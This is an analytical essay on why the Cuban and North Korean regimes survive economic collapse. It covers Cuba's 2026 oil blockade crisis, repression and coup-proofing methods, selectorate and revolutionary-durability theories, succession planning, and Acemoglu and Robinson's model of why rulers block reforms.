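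On 5 August 1994 a crowd gathered on Havana's waterfront after police stopped people from hijacking boats to leave the country. The gathering grew into the largest protest since the revolution. Police and brigades of government supporters broke it up, and Castro came to the scene. He then announced that his coastguard would no longer stop anyone from leaving. About 35,000 Cubans put to sea on rafts that summer, and their departure relieved some of the pressure on him.

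Growth had resumed by then, but output did not regain its old level until about the middle of the next decade. Cuba went about nine years without a patron, until Castro and Chávez agreed in 2000 that Venezuela would supply 55,000 barrels of oil a day. In some later years Venezuela sent as many as 100,000, according to 14ymedio's *EE UU reduce sus exportaciones de combustible a Cuba en septiembre*.

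### Cuba in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, in an operation that killed about 80 people, including Venezuelan and Cuban soldiers. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president two days later and has worked with Washington since. Venezuelan oil stopped reaching Cuba. Mexico, the island's other main supplier, also stopped sending oil after Donald Trump threatened it with tariffs. The two countries had provided 75% of Cuba's oil imports, according to The Week.

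Cuba needs about 100,000 barrels of oil a day and produces about 27,000, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in UA.News' *US sold $230 million in fuel to Cuban companies*. In October the Cuban ambassador in Moscow told Russian reporters that only one tanker of crude had reached the island all year. The crude was Russian and eased the power cuts for about two weeks (Pena, 2026, *Cuban Ambassador Reveals Limits of Russian Oil Aid*).

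This loss is smaller in barrels than the one in 1991. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was sending Cuba about 220,000 barrels a day, far more than Cuba receives or needs now. Cuba could absorb part of the 1991 cut by no longer reselling oil, but in 2026 it had much less to spare.

Cuba's main fuel supplier is now the United States. Within weeks of starting the blockade, the Trump administration let American companies sell fuel to private Cuban businesses, though not to the state. Mint's *The US cut Cuba off from the world's oil*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes small tanks of petrol and diesel arriving from Florida and Texas and private depots opening across Havana. The trade peaked in the summer, then fell from 18,100 barrels a day in August to about 11,400 in September, according to The Rio Times' *US Fuel Sales to Cuba Fall 39% in September* (2026). Even in August, these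 deliveries and Cuba's own production together met less than half of the island's needs. Some of the fuel reaches the government despite the restriction. 14ymedio, an independent Cuban news site, says it has documented official vehicles filling up through front men in private firms.

The United Nations' economic commission for Latin America (CEPAL) expects Cuban output to fall by 10.3% in 2026 and another 5.1% in 2027, according to Infobae's *Cuba enfrentará una contracción del 10.3% del PIB* (2026). In May, Monreal forecast a 15% fall for 2026, about as large as the one in 1993, though he acknowledged he was trying to put a number on uncertainty.

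On 2 December, Cuba's national utility had 1,135 megawatts of generating capacity available, about 40% of the 2,800 megawatts needed to meet demand. América TeVé's *Díaz-Canel promete desarrollo, empleo y "justicia social"* (2026) reports that the entire grid had by then collapsed nine times that year. Some provinces have gone more than 90 hours without power.

Cuba received 450,353 foreign visitors from January to August, only 35.6% of the number a year earlier, according to Infobae's *El desplome de Cuba lastra el avance de la región caribeña* (2026). About 63,000 of them came in July and August. The fuel shortage that grounded long-haul flights also shut another source of foreign currency, the nickel and cobalt mine that the Canadian company Sherritt operates at Moa.

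Food and health have suffered as well. The ration book survived the 1990s, but the government can no longer supply the rations, according to *Cuba under Embargo* (2026), from the French magazine Entrevue. It also says that the World Health Organization has confirmed the first fall in Cuban life expectancy since the 1950s. The Week cites a United Nations finding that child mortality has risen sharply. If these reports are right, Cuba is losing ground in health, the one area where it had stayed ahead of countries with similar incomes.

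The government has responded much as it did in the 1990s. In June it announced 176 economic measures, which among other things let private companies employ more than 100 people. It has also legalised private fuel sales and begun renting state petrol stations to private firms. Cuba now has 144 solar parks, with more than 1,000 megawatts of capacity, but they produce nothing at the evening peak, when the shortage is greatest, and the country has few batteries to store the midday power.

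Protests have been frequent but local. Garbey describes a woman who went with her neighbours to the local Communist Party office after more than 72 hours without electricity. The authorities restored power for a few hours. The group had risked arrest, and rights groups count more than 1,300 political prisoners. Entrevue judges the year's unrest far smaller than that of July 2021, when Cubans held the largest protests in decades.

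Miguel Díaz-Canel confirmed on 13 March that his government was in talks with Washington, and Cuba announced the release of 51 prisoners around the same time. By 30 June his foreign minister was reporting "no progress", according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Ask Cuba to Free 200+ Prisoners* (2026). Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was deep in negotiations with Cuba. On 24 November the Russian ambassador in Havana said the contacts had been sporadic and were now suspended, and that Cuba would discuss migration and humanitarian aid but not its political system. Neither government had confirmed this when América TeVé's *Rusia revela que los contactos entre Cuba y Estados Unidos están suspendidos* reported it.

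The obstacle is that Washington wants political change, and a regime that agreed to it would be negotiating its own removal. A 1996 law also bars the United States from recognising any Cuban government that includes Raúl Castro. He is 95, and a Florida grand jury indicted him in May over the shooting down of two exile planes thirty years ago.

Díaz-Canel was still president on 2 December 2026, when he opened an energy conference in Havana, and the Communist Party still governed. Infobae's *El plan militar de Donald Trump para Cuba según periódico ABC* (2026) relays a report published by the Spanish newspaper ABC at the end of November that American army planners had examined an air assault on the island by several thousand soldiers, but that Trump had given no order. An American official told ABC that Washington was still looking for a Cuban counterpart to Delcy Rodríguez, someone inside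 the regime willing to work with the United States.

### Who is to blame for Cuba's crisis?

Díaz-Canel blames the United States. After the national grid collapsed in July, he wrote that workers were trying to restore it "under the genocidal oil blockade", and hundreds of Cubans replied by criticizing his government (Castillo, 2026, *Díaz-Canel Blames "Genocidal Oil Blockade" for Fourth Nationwide Blackout of 2026*). Rubio blames the Cuban system and says nobody can fix the economy without changing the government. Both men have an obvious interest in their answers, but there is real evidence for each.

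The timing supports Díaz-Canel's view that the blockade is to blame. Oil deliveries stopped in January, and flights, the nickel mine and many power stations then stopped for lack of fuel. About 40% of Cuba's electricity comes from small stations that burn imported fuel, according to the Wall Street Journal, and the blockade has hit these hardest. The Week, which is largely critical of Cuba's government, also calls the blockade the main cause of the current troubles.

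The American embargo was doing damage long before 2026. CEPAL's *Estudio Económico de América Latina y el Caribe 2025* (2025) found that it had restricted Cuba's access to supplies the energy sector needs. CEPAL has also repeated an estimate that the embargo cost Cuba $5.06 billion in the year to February 2024, roughly half the country's annual export earnings. Any such figure depends on guessing what Cuba would have produced and sold without the embargo, so it is less reliable than the evidence about fuel.

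One argument for blaming the government is that output fell in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while Venezuelan oil was still arriving. Infobae's *La economía de Cuba se contrajo un 5% en 2025* (2026) reports estimates by University of Havana economists that output had shrunk by more than 15% since 2020 and that electricity generation fell by 13.7% in 2025 alone. The 2024–25 sugar harvest came to less than 150,000 tonnes. Moscow once bought more than twenty times that amount from Cuba in a year, and since 2023 the island has imported more sugar than it exports.

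The power stations are the clearest example of neglect. Another 40% of Cuba's electricity comes from seven large plants, nearly all well past their intended lifespan. They burn Cuban crude, and Jorge Piñón, an energy specialist at the University of Texas, says the island produces enough of it to run them, so a blockade of tankers can't explain why they break down. The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026) reports that on 1 December three of their generating units were out of service with faults and four more were in maintenance.

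Cuba's government had money it could have spent on its power plants. Electricity, gas and water together received 10.8% of national investment in 2023 and 12.7% in 2024, while the state kept building hotels that stood half empty. Garbey notes that the share rose to 37% in 2025, but the grid was already failing by then. The government also ran a budget deficit of about 14% of GDP in 2024 and printed money to cover it. US sanctions make spare parts and loans harder to get, so they probably caused some of the plants' decay too.

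CEPAL's forecasts offer a rough way to separate the two causes for 2026. In late 2025 it expected the Cuban economy to grow by 0.1% in 2026. In April it forecast a 6.5% contraction instead, and in August it revised that to 10.3%, according to 14ymedio's *La Cepal pronostica una caída del 10,3% de la economía cubana* (2026). If the first forecast is the baseline, the cutoff accounts for the entire projected contraction.

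But CEPAL had underestimated Cuba's decline before. Its *Balance Preliminar de las Economías de América Latina y el Caribe 2025* (2025) estimated that the economy shrank by 1.5% that year, which the commission later revised to 3.8%. If the economy would have kept shrinking by 3.8% a year without the cutoff, the cutoff would account for about 6.5 of the 10.3 points, or a little under two-thirds. The University of Havana's economists think the economy shrank by 5% in 2025, which would make the share about half.

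So the blockade is probably the larger cause of the collapse in 2026, and years of bad investment explain much of why a cutoff could do so much harm. *Accadde oggi, 25 novembre 2016* (2026), from the Italian news agency LaPresse, similarly describes the blockade as worsening a crisis that earlier American sanctions and a failed domestic financial reform had been deepening for years.

### Why a regime can outlast a shock like this

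The depth of the slump is a poor predictor of whether a regime will fall. North Korea lost about 30% of its output and hundreds of thousands of lives, Cuba lost about a third of its output, and neither government came close to losing power.

The survival budget helps to explain why, because it does not include food for ordinary people. When North Korea's income collapsed, the government stopped feeding much of the north-east but kept feeding the army, so the regime stayed solvent. Hunger threatens a ruler only if it makes people harder to control or reaches soldiers and their families.

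Tolerating markets reduces the strain further, because people who can buy food from traders no longer need it from the state. North Korea and Cuba both did this reluctantly in the 1990s, and Cuba is doing it again with private fuel. Traders also come to depend less on the state, which may be why both governments later reversed some of these concessions.

A regime that loses its patron needs another source of income before its reserves run out and its officers start to doubt that they will be paid. Cuba turned to tourism and remittances in the 1990s, and later to Venezuelan support. North Korea received aid from donors, including its enemies. Neither regime could have known in 1991 that it would find this income. Both examples are also regimes that survived, and another government could have done the same things and still fallen.

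The Soviet Union withdrew its support from North Korea and Cuba because it was broke, not to topple either regime, and it didn't mind who replaced it as their patron. The United States tightened its embargo on Cuba in 1992 and 1996, hoping to bring Castro down, but it did not stop other countries from shipping him oil.

In 2026 the United States is trying to block each of Cuba's ways out of its slump. It has threatened one supplier with tariffs and taken control of another's exports. The Rio Times' *US Sanctions Cuban Oil Shippers, Two Ships* (2026) reports that on 5 November it sanctioned two Cubans, six companies and two ships, and opened four sectors of the Cuban economy to further sanctions. The Russian ambassador in Havana admits that the risk of American penalties deters Russian companies from investing in Cuba. China remains the island's largest supplier of solar panels, but its sales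 of panels to Cuba fell by 83% in the first seven months of the year. Unlike an ordinary slump, this one is run by American officials who can respond to what the Cuban government does, and they add companies to the sanctions list almost every week.

American pressure has limits, some of which Washington set itself. The fuel it allows into private hands keeps lorries moving and refrigerators cold, which probably makes an uprising less likely. The administration may also accept much less than the end of the regime. In Venezuela it removed the president but left most of his government in place and did not insist on elections.

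This makes Cuba in 2026 hard to use as evidence about backwardness. If the regime falls next year, it will have fallen to a blockade by the world's richest country, possibly followed by an invasion, and not simply to low growth. Decades of relative decline have not brought the regime down, but they have made it much easier for an enemy to try. A richer Cuba would have had modern power stations, fuel reserves and the credit to pay shippers for the risk of defying Washington, and the United States might have hesitated to blockade it.

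## Why do the army, the elite and the public not remove the rulers?

A ruler can lose power at home either to a public revolt or to a coup by people in his own army and government. North Koreans and Cubans had plenty of reason to try one or the other in the 1990s, and Cubans do now.

Revolts and coups call for different defences, and guarding against one can make the other more likely. A ruler who builds a large army to frighten the public also gives that army the means to overthrow him quickly.

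### Why angry people mostly stay at home

Suppose that nine in ten people in a city want the government gone, and that a crowd of 100,000 could bring it down. One more person barely changes the crowd's chance of success. Anyone who stays at home still gets the new government if the crowd succeeds, and doesn't risk prison if it fails. Each person therefore does best by staying at home and hoping that others go, and if everyone reasons like this, nobody goes. Social scientists call this a collective action problem.

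People do sometimes revolt, partly because the risk to each of them falls as the crowd grows. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that the size of a protest can then depend on who is willing to go first. Suppose that one of ten neighbours will protest alone, the second will join if she sees one person in the street, the third if he sees two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. All ten end up protesting. But if the police arrest the second neighbour the night before, the third sees only one protester and stays home, and so do the other seven, although all eight are as angry as before.

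So a government can prevent protests without making people content, either by arresting the few who would start one or by keeping everyone else from learning how many people agree with them. The same example shows why revolutions surprise almost everyone, since a tiny change can turn a protest of one person into a protest of ten. The ruler of a quiet country may be much less secure than he seems.

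### How the Kims prevent a revolt

Byman and Lind describe three tools that the Kim family uses against revolt: social policy, ideology and force.

Clergy, workers, students and businesspeople often lead revolutions, and North Korea's social policy keeps these groups from organising one. Kim Il Sung's government took land and factories from their owners, suppressed the churches and put students into a party youth league. The party set up and runs every organisation in the country, so North Koreans have no independent union, congregation or club where they can find out who else is unhappy.

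The state also sorts families into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" classes, largely by what their ancestors did under Japanese rule and in the Korean War. This status, called *songbun*, helps decide where people live, how much they eat and whether they work in an office or a mine. One relative's offence can lower the whole family's status, and families can rarely raise it. During the famine, residents of Pyongyang, most of them from the core class, sometimes received double the rations of people in the provinces. The people who lived closest to the seat of government therefore had the most to lose by rebelling.

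By one estimate, North Korean elementary schools spend 35% of teaching time on political education. Adults attend political study groups. Propagandists rely more on nationalism than Marxism, saying that Kim Il Sung's guerrillas freed Korea from Japan and that his family now protects it from the Americans. They no longer deny that South Korea is richer, but they say South Koreans owe their comfort to Kim Jong Il because his strong army prevented a war. Outsiders can't tell how many people believe this, and Byman and Lind acknowledge that the public may only be repeating slogans out of fear.

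The North Korean government also keeps control through force and surveillance. Every household belongs to an *inminban*, a neighbourhood unit of thirty to fifty families watched by an official, usually a middle-aged woman. The police make surprise visits to people's homes. Party officials keep watch in factories and colleges, and several security agencies run their own informers.

Informers make it nearly impossible to build an opposition organisation large enough to matter, even if they don't stop people complaining in private. Suppose that one adult in fifty informs for the police. A group of five friends has a 90% chance of including no informer, so they can complain at home fairly safely. That chance falls to 36% for a random group of 50 people and to less than 2% for a group of 200.

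The punishments are extreme. Byman and Lind cite an estimate that perhaps 200,000 people were in political prison camps, roughly one North Korean in 120. Under a policy called "three generations", the state may also punish an offender's parents, children, aunts, uncles and cousins, in serious cases by sending the whole family to a camp. This may deter even people who would risk their own lives. During the famine, according to Andrei Lankov, North Korea's starving farmers died without rebelling.

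Kim Jong Un has kept these methods and added to them. *Strategies of Political Control under Kim Jong Un* (2023) describes him co-opting traders and farmers while also repressing them. During the Covid pandemic he returned to "coercive distribution", handing out necessities so that people depend on the state and fear losing them.

### How Cuba manages with less violence

Byman and Lind borrow a distinction between totalitarian governments, which punish disloyalty with torture, camps and executions, and "post-totalitarian" ones, under which a disloyal person is more likely to lose a job or a child's place at university. They classify North Korea as totalitarian. Cuba today is closer to post-totalitarian.

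Castro set up the Committees for the Defence of the Revolution in 1960, with a branch on nearly every block. Their volunteers help with vaccination drives, clean streets and report on their neighbours. For decades the state employed almost everyone, so it could punish most critics just by firing them. That threat has weakened now that many Cubans work for private firms or live on money from relatives in Florida.

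The protests of July 2021 were the largest test of this system. On 11 July people in San Antonio de los Baños, a town near Havana, marched against power cuts and shortages and broadcast the march live from their phones. By evening people were protesting in dozens of towns. In Granovetter's terms, the videos showed everyone at once how many others were already protesting. The government cut mobile internet access, Díaz-Canel called his supporters onto the streets in a television address, and police cleared most of the streets within two days.

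The heavier punishment came later, in court. Courts can frighten a whole town by giving long sentences to a small share of its people. Prisoners Defenders, a rights group in Madrid, counts 210 protesters convicted of sedition, with an average sentence of 10.1 years, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Has Record 1,353 Political Prisoners* (2026). Lizandra Góngora, one of the women jailed after the protests, is serving 14 years. Nobody has a reliable count of the crowds, but if 50,000 people took part, about one in 240 received a sedition sentence.

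When dissidents called another march for that November, police and government supporters surrounded the organisers' homes, and hardly anyone turned out. Hundreds of thousands of Cubans, including many of the young people most likely to protest again, left for the United States over the next two years.

Cuba's government still tries to stop protests before they start. Calvo (2026), in *A horas del quinto aniversario del 11J, Cuba batió su récord*, reports a complaint by Prisoners Defenders that the government jailed journalists, YouTubers, a rapper and an evangelical pastor to prevent mobilisation on the fifth anniversary of the protests. Such people have audiences, so they could show others that a protest had begun.

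Most of the pressure on Cubans stops short of a trial. Cubalex, a Cuban legal aid group, recorded 313 threats or acts of coercion, 287 police surveillance operations and 257 arbitrary detentions in the first half of 2026, according to Infobae's *Cubalex documentó 919 víctimas de violaciones de derechos humanos en Cuba* (2026). Its total for all abuses was 48% higher than in the previous six months, though the group attributes part of the rise to better monitoring. The government pardoned 2,010 convicts in April, but it also withdrew prison benefits from at least 11 people jailed over the 2021 protests. Because officials can withdraw these benefits, they can influence how prisoners and their families behave.

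The authorities respond even to very small protests. Infobae's *El grito desde un techo en Sancti Spíritus* (2026) describes how Oscar Echevarría, a tattoo artist, stood on his own roof and shouted "Down with the dictatorship". The head of the province's anti-subversion department, a major, led the operation to arrest him. One person protesting openly can lead others to join, and the police couldn't know how many of the people listening would do so.

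Prisoners Defenders counted 1,353 political prisoners in Cuba at the end of October 2026, the most in its records. The Cuban government rejects the label. The group also seems to define the term broadly, since it says that only 26 of the 39 people it added that month had cases involving protest or political expression. If the count is right and Cuba's population matches the lowest recent estimate, about one Cuban in 6,000 is a political prisoner. By these rough figures, North Korea has imprisoned its people at about fifty times that rate.

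Cuba's milder methods deter less protest than North Korea's. *Cuba Witnesses Unprecedented Surge in Street Protests* (Guevara, 2026) reports that the Cuban Observatory of Conflicts counted 107 street protests in June 2026, nearly twice the previous monthly record of 54, set that March. Cubalex, which counts separately, found 48 in October, according to *Prisons Took 51% of Cuba's Logged Repression* (The Rio Times, 2026). Nobody reports anything comparable from North Korea. Cuba's prison sentences haven't stopped people from protesting, but so far they have kept local protests from merging into a nationwide one like that of July 2021.

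### Why an insider stays loyal to a bad ruler

Generals and ministers can act together more easily, because a few dozen of them might be enough for a coup. The best-known explanation of why they hold back is selectorate theory, from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors.

Selectorate theory distinguishes two groups. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone eligible for a place in the ruling coalition. In a one-party state, it might be the party's members. The ruling coalition, called the winning coalition, is a smaller group of size W within the selectorate. The ratio W/S is called the loyalty norm. When it is low, each insider is easy to replace and has more reason to be loyal.

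Insiders have reason to stay loyal to the ruler because they can't hold a challenger to his promises. He needs help from some of them to take power, but afterwards he can fill his coalition with anyone in the selectorate. If he chooses more or less at random, each helper's chance of a place is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate.

Take the invented coalition used earlier for the survival budget, with 200,000 members who each receive $5,000 a year, and suppose that the ruler draws them from a party of 2 million. The loyalty norm is 0.1. A challenger promises to double everyone's pay to $10,000, which is the most he could afford from a budget of $2 billion even if he abolished the police. An insider who helps him has a 10% chance of $10,000 and a 90% chance of ending up with an ordinary income of $1,300:

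0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $1,300 = $2,170

That is less than half of what he gets now, so he stays loyal. If the party had only 400,000 members, the loyalty norm would be 0.5 and the same promise would be worth $5,650, enough to tempt him. But if the coup also had a 50% chance of failing and leaving him in prison with nothing, the promise would be worth only $2,825 in the smaller party, and he would stay loyal in a party of either size.

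In the same example, a poor ruler with a party of 2 million could save money by cutting each insider's pay to a little over $2,170 and still be the better choice. Byman and Lind similarly conclude from this line of research that a ruler with a small coalition can survive a badly run economy because he needs less money to keep his supporters.

The theory is hard to check against real numbers. Byman and Lind put the North Koreans who matter at between 200 and 5,000, depending on where one draws the line, and cite estimates of 1 to 3 million for the broader elite. Those figures make the loyalty norm at most 0.005, but the broader group includes relatives with no influence, and it is difficult to refute a theory when its main quantity could be off by a factor of 25. The theory also assumes that insiders can't trust a challenger. Old friends sometimes can trust each other, which gives a ruler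 good reason to break up friendships among his generals.

### How the Kims guard against their own army

Coup-proofing means arranging the armed forces and security services so that none of them can seize power alone. Under such an arrangement, a North Korean colonel who wanted to overthrow Kim Jong Un would need help from outside his own force.

A North Korean officer planning a coup would first need accomplices. Anyone he approached might belong to one of several agencies that spy on the army and on each other. In 2010 Byman and Lind counted nine party bureaus involved in intelligence, two security ministries and two more bodies inside the armed forces, with separate lines of reporting to Kim Jong Il. An officer who hears of a plot has to assume that someone in another agency has heard of it too, so the safest thing he can do is report it first.

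The colonel would then have to move troops. Political commissars, officers who answer to the party, watch commanders for disloyalty. If he got his men to Pyongyang, he would meet forces that exist partly to stop him. The Guard Command, which protects the leader, had about 50,000 men in 2010, with their own tanks, artillery and aircraft. The Pyongyang Defense Command had another 70,000.

He would also be giving up a comfortable life. The most favoured families have good flats in the capital and shop in special stores that stock red meat and leather shoes, and the leader gives imported cars and watches as presents. Nuclear weapons probably also help keep the generals loyal, since their army, though hungry, has a weapon that South Korea's lacks.

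These arrangements weaken the army. Kim Jong Il chose commanders more for loyalty than skill, kept strong units at home to protect himself and discouraged officers from talking to one another. Byman and Lind expect such an army to fight badly, which is a serious problem for a ruler who also fears invasion.

Byman and Lind praised Kim Jong Il's "military first" policy as a way of buying the army's support. *Why North Korea Survives* (Greitens, 2024) treats the policy as a danger that his son, Kim Jong Un, had to correct. Kim Jong Il reportedly faced an attempted military coup and assassination attempts. Kim Jong Un replaced his father's military supporters with civilians from the party, reduced the role of the National Defence Commission, through which his father had ruled, and put the army back under party control. Greitens notes that communist one-party states tend to have fewer coups than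 other dictatorships, perhaps because of their commissars, purges and party discipline.

Her account is more convincing on this point, because giving an army money and influence also makes it better able to act alone. But the reports of plots against Kim Jong Il come from a very secretive country, and none of the plots succeeded.

Kim Jong Un has also shown that relatives are not safe. In 2013 he ordered the execution of Jang Song Thaek, his uncle by marriage, whom his father had trusted with sensitive posts. Purges like this remind insiders that the ruler can replace them, which helps him keep power, according to selectorate theory. They can also backfire, since an official who expects to be purged next has less to lose by plotting.

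Insiders are also deterred from removing the rulers by fear of what would come next. For a book published in May 2026, Jieun Baek interviewed former diplomats, party officials and businessmen who had fled North Korea. According to Asian Review of Books' *“Privileged But Powerless” by Jieun Baek*, she found that many members of the elite stay loyal out of fear and self-preservation, and that the state watches the most senior people most closely. Members of the elite have also done things for which a new government might punish them. Her interviewees all chose to leave, so they are probably more disillusioned than the colleagues who stayed, but their testimony suggests that the regime could survive even if many insiders privately stopped believing in it.

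### Did revolution make these regimes durable?

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way think the explanation starts with how a regime came to power. Their *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022) opens with the Soviet Union in June 1941. Stalin had starved and terrorised his citizens and purged his officers, and the German army was destroying his forces. Conditions were ideal for a revolt or a coup, but neither toppled him.

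Levitsky and Way argue that revolutionaries who take power by force and try to remake society make enemies at home and abroad. These enemies often start a war against the new government. The war destroys some governments, as it did in Cambodia and Afghanistan. In those that survive, the two argue, years of fighting unite the leaders, build a strong and loyal security force, and wipe out rivals such as churches, landowners and the old army. After that, hardly anyone is left who could organise a revolt or a coup.

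*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, a 2020 article that the two wrote with Jean Lachapelle and Adam Casey, supports this with data on all authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2015. Regimes that began in violent social revolution lasted unusually long, often despite poor economic performance and disastrous policies. But there have been only about twenty such regimes. Revolution may also explain only part of their durability, because a movement disciplined enough to win one might have governed for a long time even without a war to unite it.

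Cuba fits the theory well. Castro's guerrillas replaced Batista's army with their own in 1959, defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and put down a rural rebellion over the next few years. Much of the old upper and middle class left for Florida. In 1989 Castro executed Arnaldo Ochoa, one of the country's most decorated generals, after a trial for drug trafficking, and the army did not rebel. He then put army officers in charge of the interior ministry, though a ruler who feared his army would have kept the police separate as a counterweight.

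North Korea fits this pattern less well. Soviet troops occupied the North in 1945 and put Kim Il Sung in charge, so he did not come to power through a revolution from below. Levitsky and Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* has a chapter on Cuba and Iran but none on North Korea. But North Korea did go through the later steps. Kim redistributed the land, fought a devastating war from 1950 to 1953 and purged his rivals. The families of his old guerrilla comrades still hold many of the top posts. War and purges may be enough to produce a united elite, whoever brought the rulers to power.

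The hard years of the 1990s did not properly test either account, because both governments went on supplying their armies. If they had stopped, bought loyalty should have disappeared, while loyalty formed in a revolution should have lasted. The way each country organises its forces is better evidence. North Korea's leaders have kept about 120,000 soldiers around the capital, partly to protect themselves from other soldiers, which suggests that they do not rely on shared revolutionary loyalty. Castro, by contrast, merged his chains of command after 1989. Levitsky and Way's account therefore fits Cuba better, and Byman and Lind's toolbox fits North Korea better.

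Byman and Lind raise a serious objection to their own account. Perhaps only strong regimes can run so many informers and guard units, in which case the tools are more a sign of strength than a cause of it. They partly accept this, but reply that informers do make plotting harder. The tools improve a ruler's chances without guaranteeing survival. Their 2010 article illustrated the tools with Tunisia, Egypt and Syria, among other countries, but the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell early the next year, and Syria's fell in December 2024.

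### What happens when a leader dies?

A leader's death is dangerous for the regime because insiders don't know who will reward them next or whether he will want their support. An heir whom everyone expects can therefore hold the coalition together.

Kim Il Sung gave his son Kim Jong Il fourteen years to prepare to rule. In 2010 Byman and Lind warned that Kim Jong Il had not done the same for his own successor, and that his sudden death could divide the elite and possibly bring down the regime. Kim Jong Il presented his son Kim Jong Un to the public that September and died fifteen months later, but the regime survived. This may be because Kim Jong Un was better prepared than he looked from outside. According to Greitens, recent research suggests that he had begun surrounding himself with friendly officials several years before he took over.

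Kim now seems to be preparing a successor much earlier. South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) told lawmakers on 1 September 2026 that he had in effect chosen his daughter Ju Ae, who is thought to be 13 (International Business Times, *Kim Jong Un's Daughter Ju Ae Emerges as North Korea's Likely Heir*). In October the agency said that about 60% of her public appearances have had a military theme (Jung, 2026, *N. Korea builds ‘military leader' narrative around Kim Ju-ae*). In December it added that she probably has a younger sibling. The agency was still checking whether she also has an older brother, but did not think any such brother was in line to succeed (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter*).

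Some South Korean lawmakers think it is too early to call Kim Jong Un's daughter the heir, because he is only 42. She would be a fairly safe choice for him. Discontented generals could rally round an adult heir, and if he named nobody, they might start fighting over the succession early. A girl of 13 can't lead a coup, and officers who see her beside the missiles have reason to expect that the family will stay in power and that they will probably keep their own positions.

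Cuba's leaders have handed over power while still alive. Fidel Castro fell ill in 2006 and passed his duties to his brother Raúl, who had run the armed forces since 1959, so the army already knew and obeyed him. Miguel Díaz-Canel, who was born after the revolution and never commanded an army, succeeded Raúl as president in 2018 and as party leader in 2021.

This handover is incomplete. Raúl Castro holds no office, but he keeps the loyalty of the armed forces and approved the economic reforms announced in June, according to Semana's *Reaparece Raúl Castro y sorprende en pleno evento público* (2026). Castro is 95, and Carlos Alzugaray, a retired Cuban ambassador, predicts that Díaz-Canel will not last once Castro dies, according to Infobae's *El exdiplomático Carlos Alzugaray prevé que la muerte de Raúl Castro precipitará* (2026). By his account, Castro's most trusted possible successor was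 his former son-in-law, Luis Alberto Rodríguez López-Calleja, who ran the military's holding company GAESA until his death in 2022. The grandson who has been talking to Washington has no seat in the leadership and a reputation as a playboy, and Alzugaray doubts that the generals would follow him. The grandson's new role has also upset some of the government's supporters on the left, according to La Prensa's *Las reformas y el nieto de Raúl Castro le abren una grieta* (2026).

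Alzugaray also says that Washington offered to let the Castros move to Moscow with their money. He is repeating what he has heard about secret talks, so the details may be wrong. But such an offer would be weak because it would take care of one family and leave thousands of officers and officials to face the next government, and those officers command the troops.

Raúl Castro's death is a greater danger to the Cuban regime under Levitsky and Way's theory than under selectorate theory, because the unity that Levitsky and Way describe existed among people who had fought together, and few of them are left. Under selectorate theory, the regime is more likely to survive, provided that someone can keep paying the generals. That is hard with GAESA's hotels half empty and no fuel for the planes.

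### The people who do the watching and the shooting

All of these methods require many people. North Korea has about 26 million inhabitants. If an average household has four members, running the neighbourhood units alone takes between 130,000 and 220,000 women, not counting police, prison guards and soldiers. Cuba needs judges to sentence protesters and needed a major to bring a tattoo artist down from his roof.

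Each of these people can do the job badly or refuse to do it. After the famine, North Korean border guards and train conductors took bribes to let people through, because they were hungry too. A neighbourhood official can fail to report a visitor. Kim Jong Un has since tightened the border and reduced the opportunities for bribery, but he had to rely on other guards and officials to do that.

A ruler is most at risk when a crowd gathers and an officer has to decide whether to order his men to fire. The officer watches what other officers do, much as people in Granovetter's model watch how many others have joined a riot before deciding whether to join. Byman and Lind note that the middle ranks of Eastern Europe's armed forces abandoned their communist rulers despite having done well under them. Unless AI can replace soldiers and their officers, a ruler has to send people to face the crowd,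 and some of them may have relatives in it.

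## Why do rulers keep a country closed when opening would make it richer?

A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades has a reason to want growth, as Olson argued. China's Communist Party began letting in markets and foreign companies in the late 1970s, and it still governs the country, which is now far richer. The rulers of North Korea and Cuba have been able to see this example for more than forty years, and both have tried parts of it but repeatedly pulled back.

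### When blocking a reform pays

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains such choices by a "political replacement effect". A reform or new technology can make a country richer but its ruler easier to remove. If it endangers him enough, he will block the change even when it costs nothing to introduce. The paper counts new institutions as innovations along with new machines, so its model covers opening an economy to trade or private business. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which later awarded the two economists a shared Nobel prize, credited them with helping to explain why some rulers adopt institutions that promote growth and others don't.

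In the model, the ruler first decides whether to allow a reform. The citizens then find out how costly it would be to replace him, which depends partly on luck, and decide whether to do it. If they do, he gets nothing from then on. He blocks the reform if

q_block > g × q_reform

Here q_block is the ruler's chance of keeping power if he blocks the reform, and q_reform is his chance if he allows it. The ratio g is the size of the economy with the reform divided by its size without it. His tax income grows in proportion to the economy, so holding power is worth g times as much to him after a reform.

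Acemoglu and Robinson write μ for the advantage that the ruler has over any challenger after a reform. Without the reform he has a larger advantage, γμ, where γ is at least 1. But blocking also gives the citizens a reason to remove him, because a new ruler would bring in the reform and raise output by g − 1. So

q_reform = ½ + μ

q_block = ½ + γμ − (g − 1)

with both chances limited to between 0 and 1.

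The table shows how three imaginary rulers would respond to a reform that would raise output by 20% (g = 1.2) but cut the ruler's advantage to a third of what it would be without the reform.

| Ruler | μ | Chance of keeping power if he reforms | Chance if he blocks | Value of reforming (g × q_reform) | Value of blocking (q_block) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 55% | 45% | 0.66 | 0.45 | Reform |
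| In between | 0.20 | 70% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.90 | Block |
| Entrenched | 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 | Reform |

The weak ruler reforms because the citizens will probably remove him if he doesn't. The entrenched ruler reforms to collect the extra revenue, since nobody can remove him either way. The ruler in between is fairly safe, but reform would put him at risk, so he gives up a 20% gain to have a 90% chance of survival instead of 70%. With these figures, a ruler blocks the reform if μ is between about 0.17 and 0.33.

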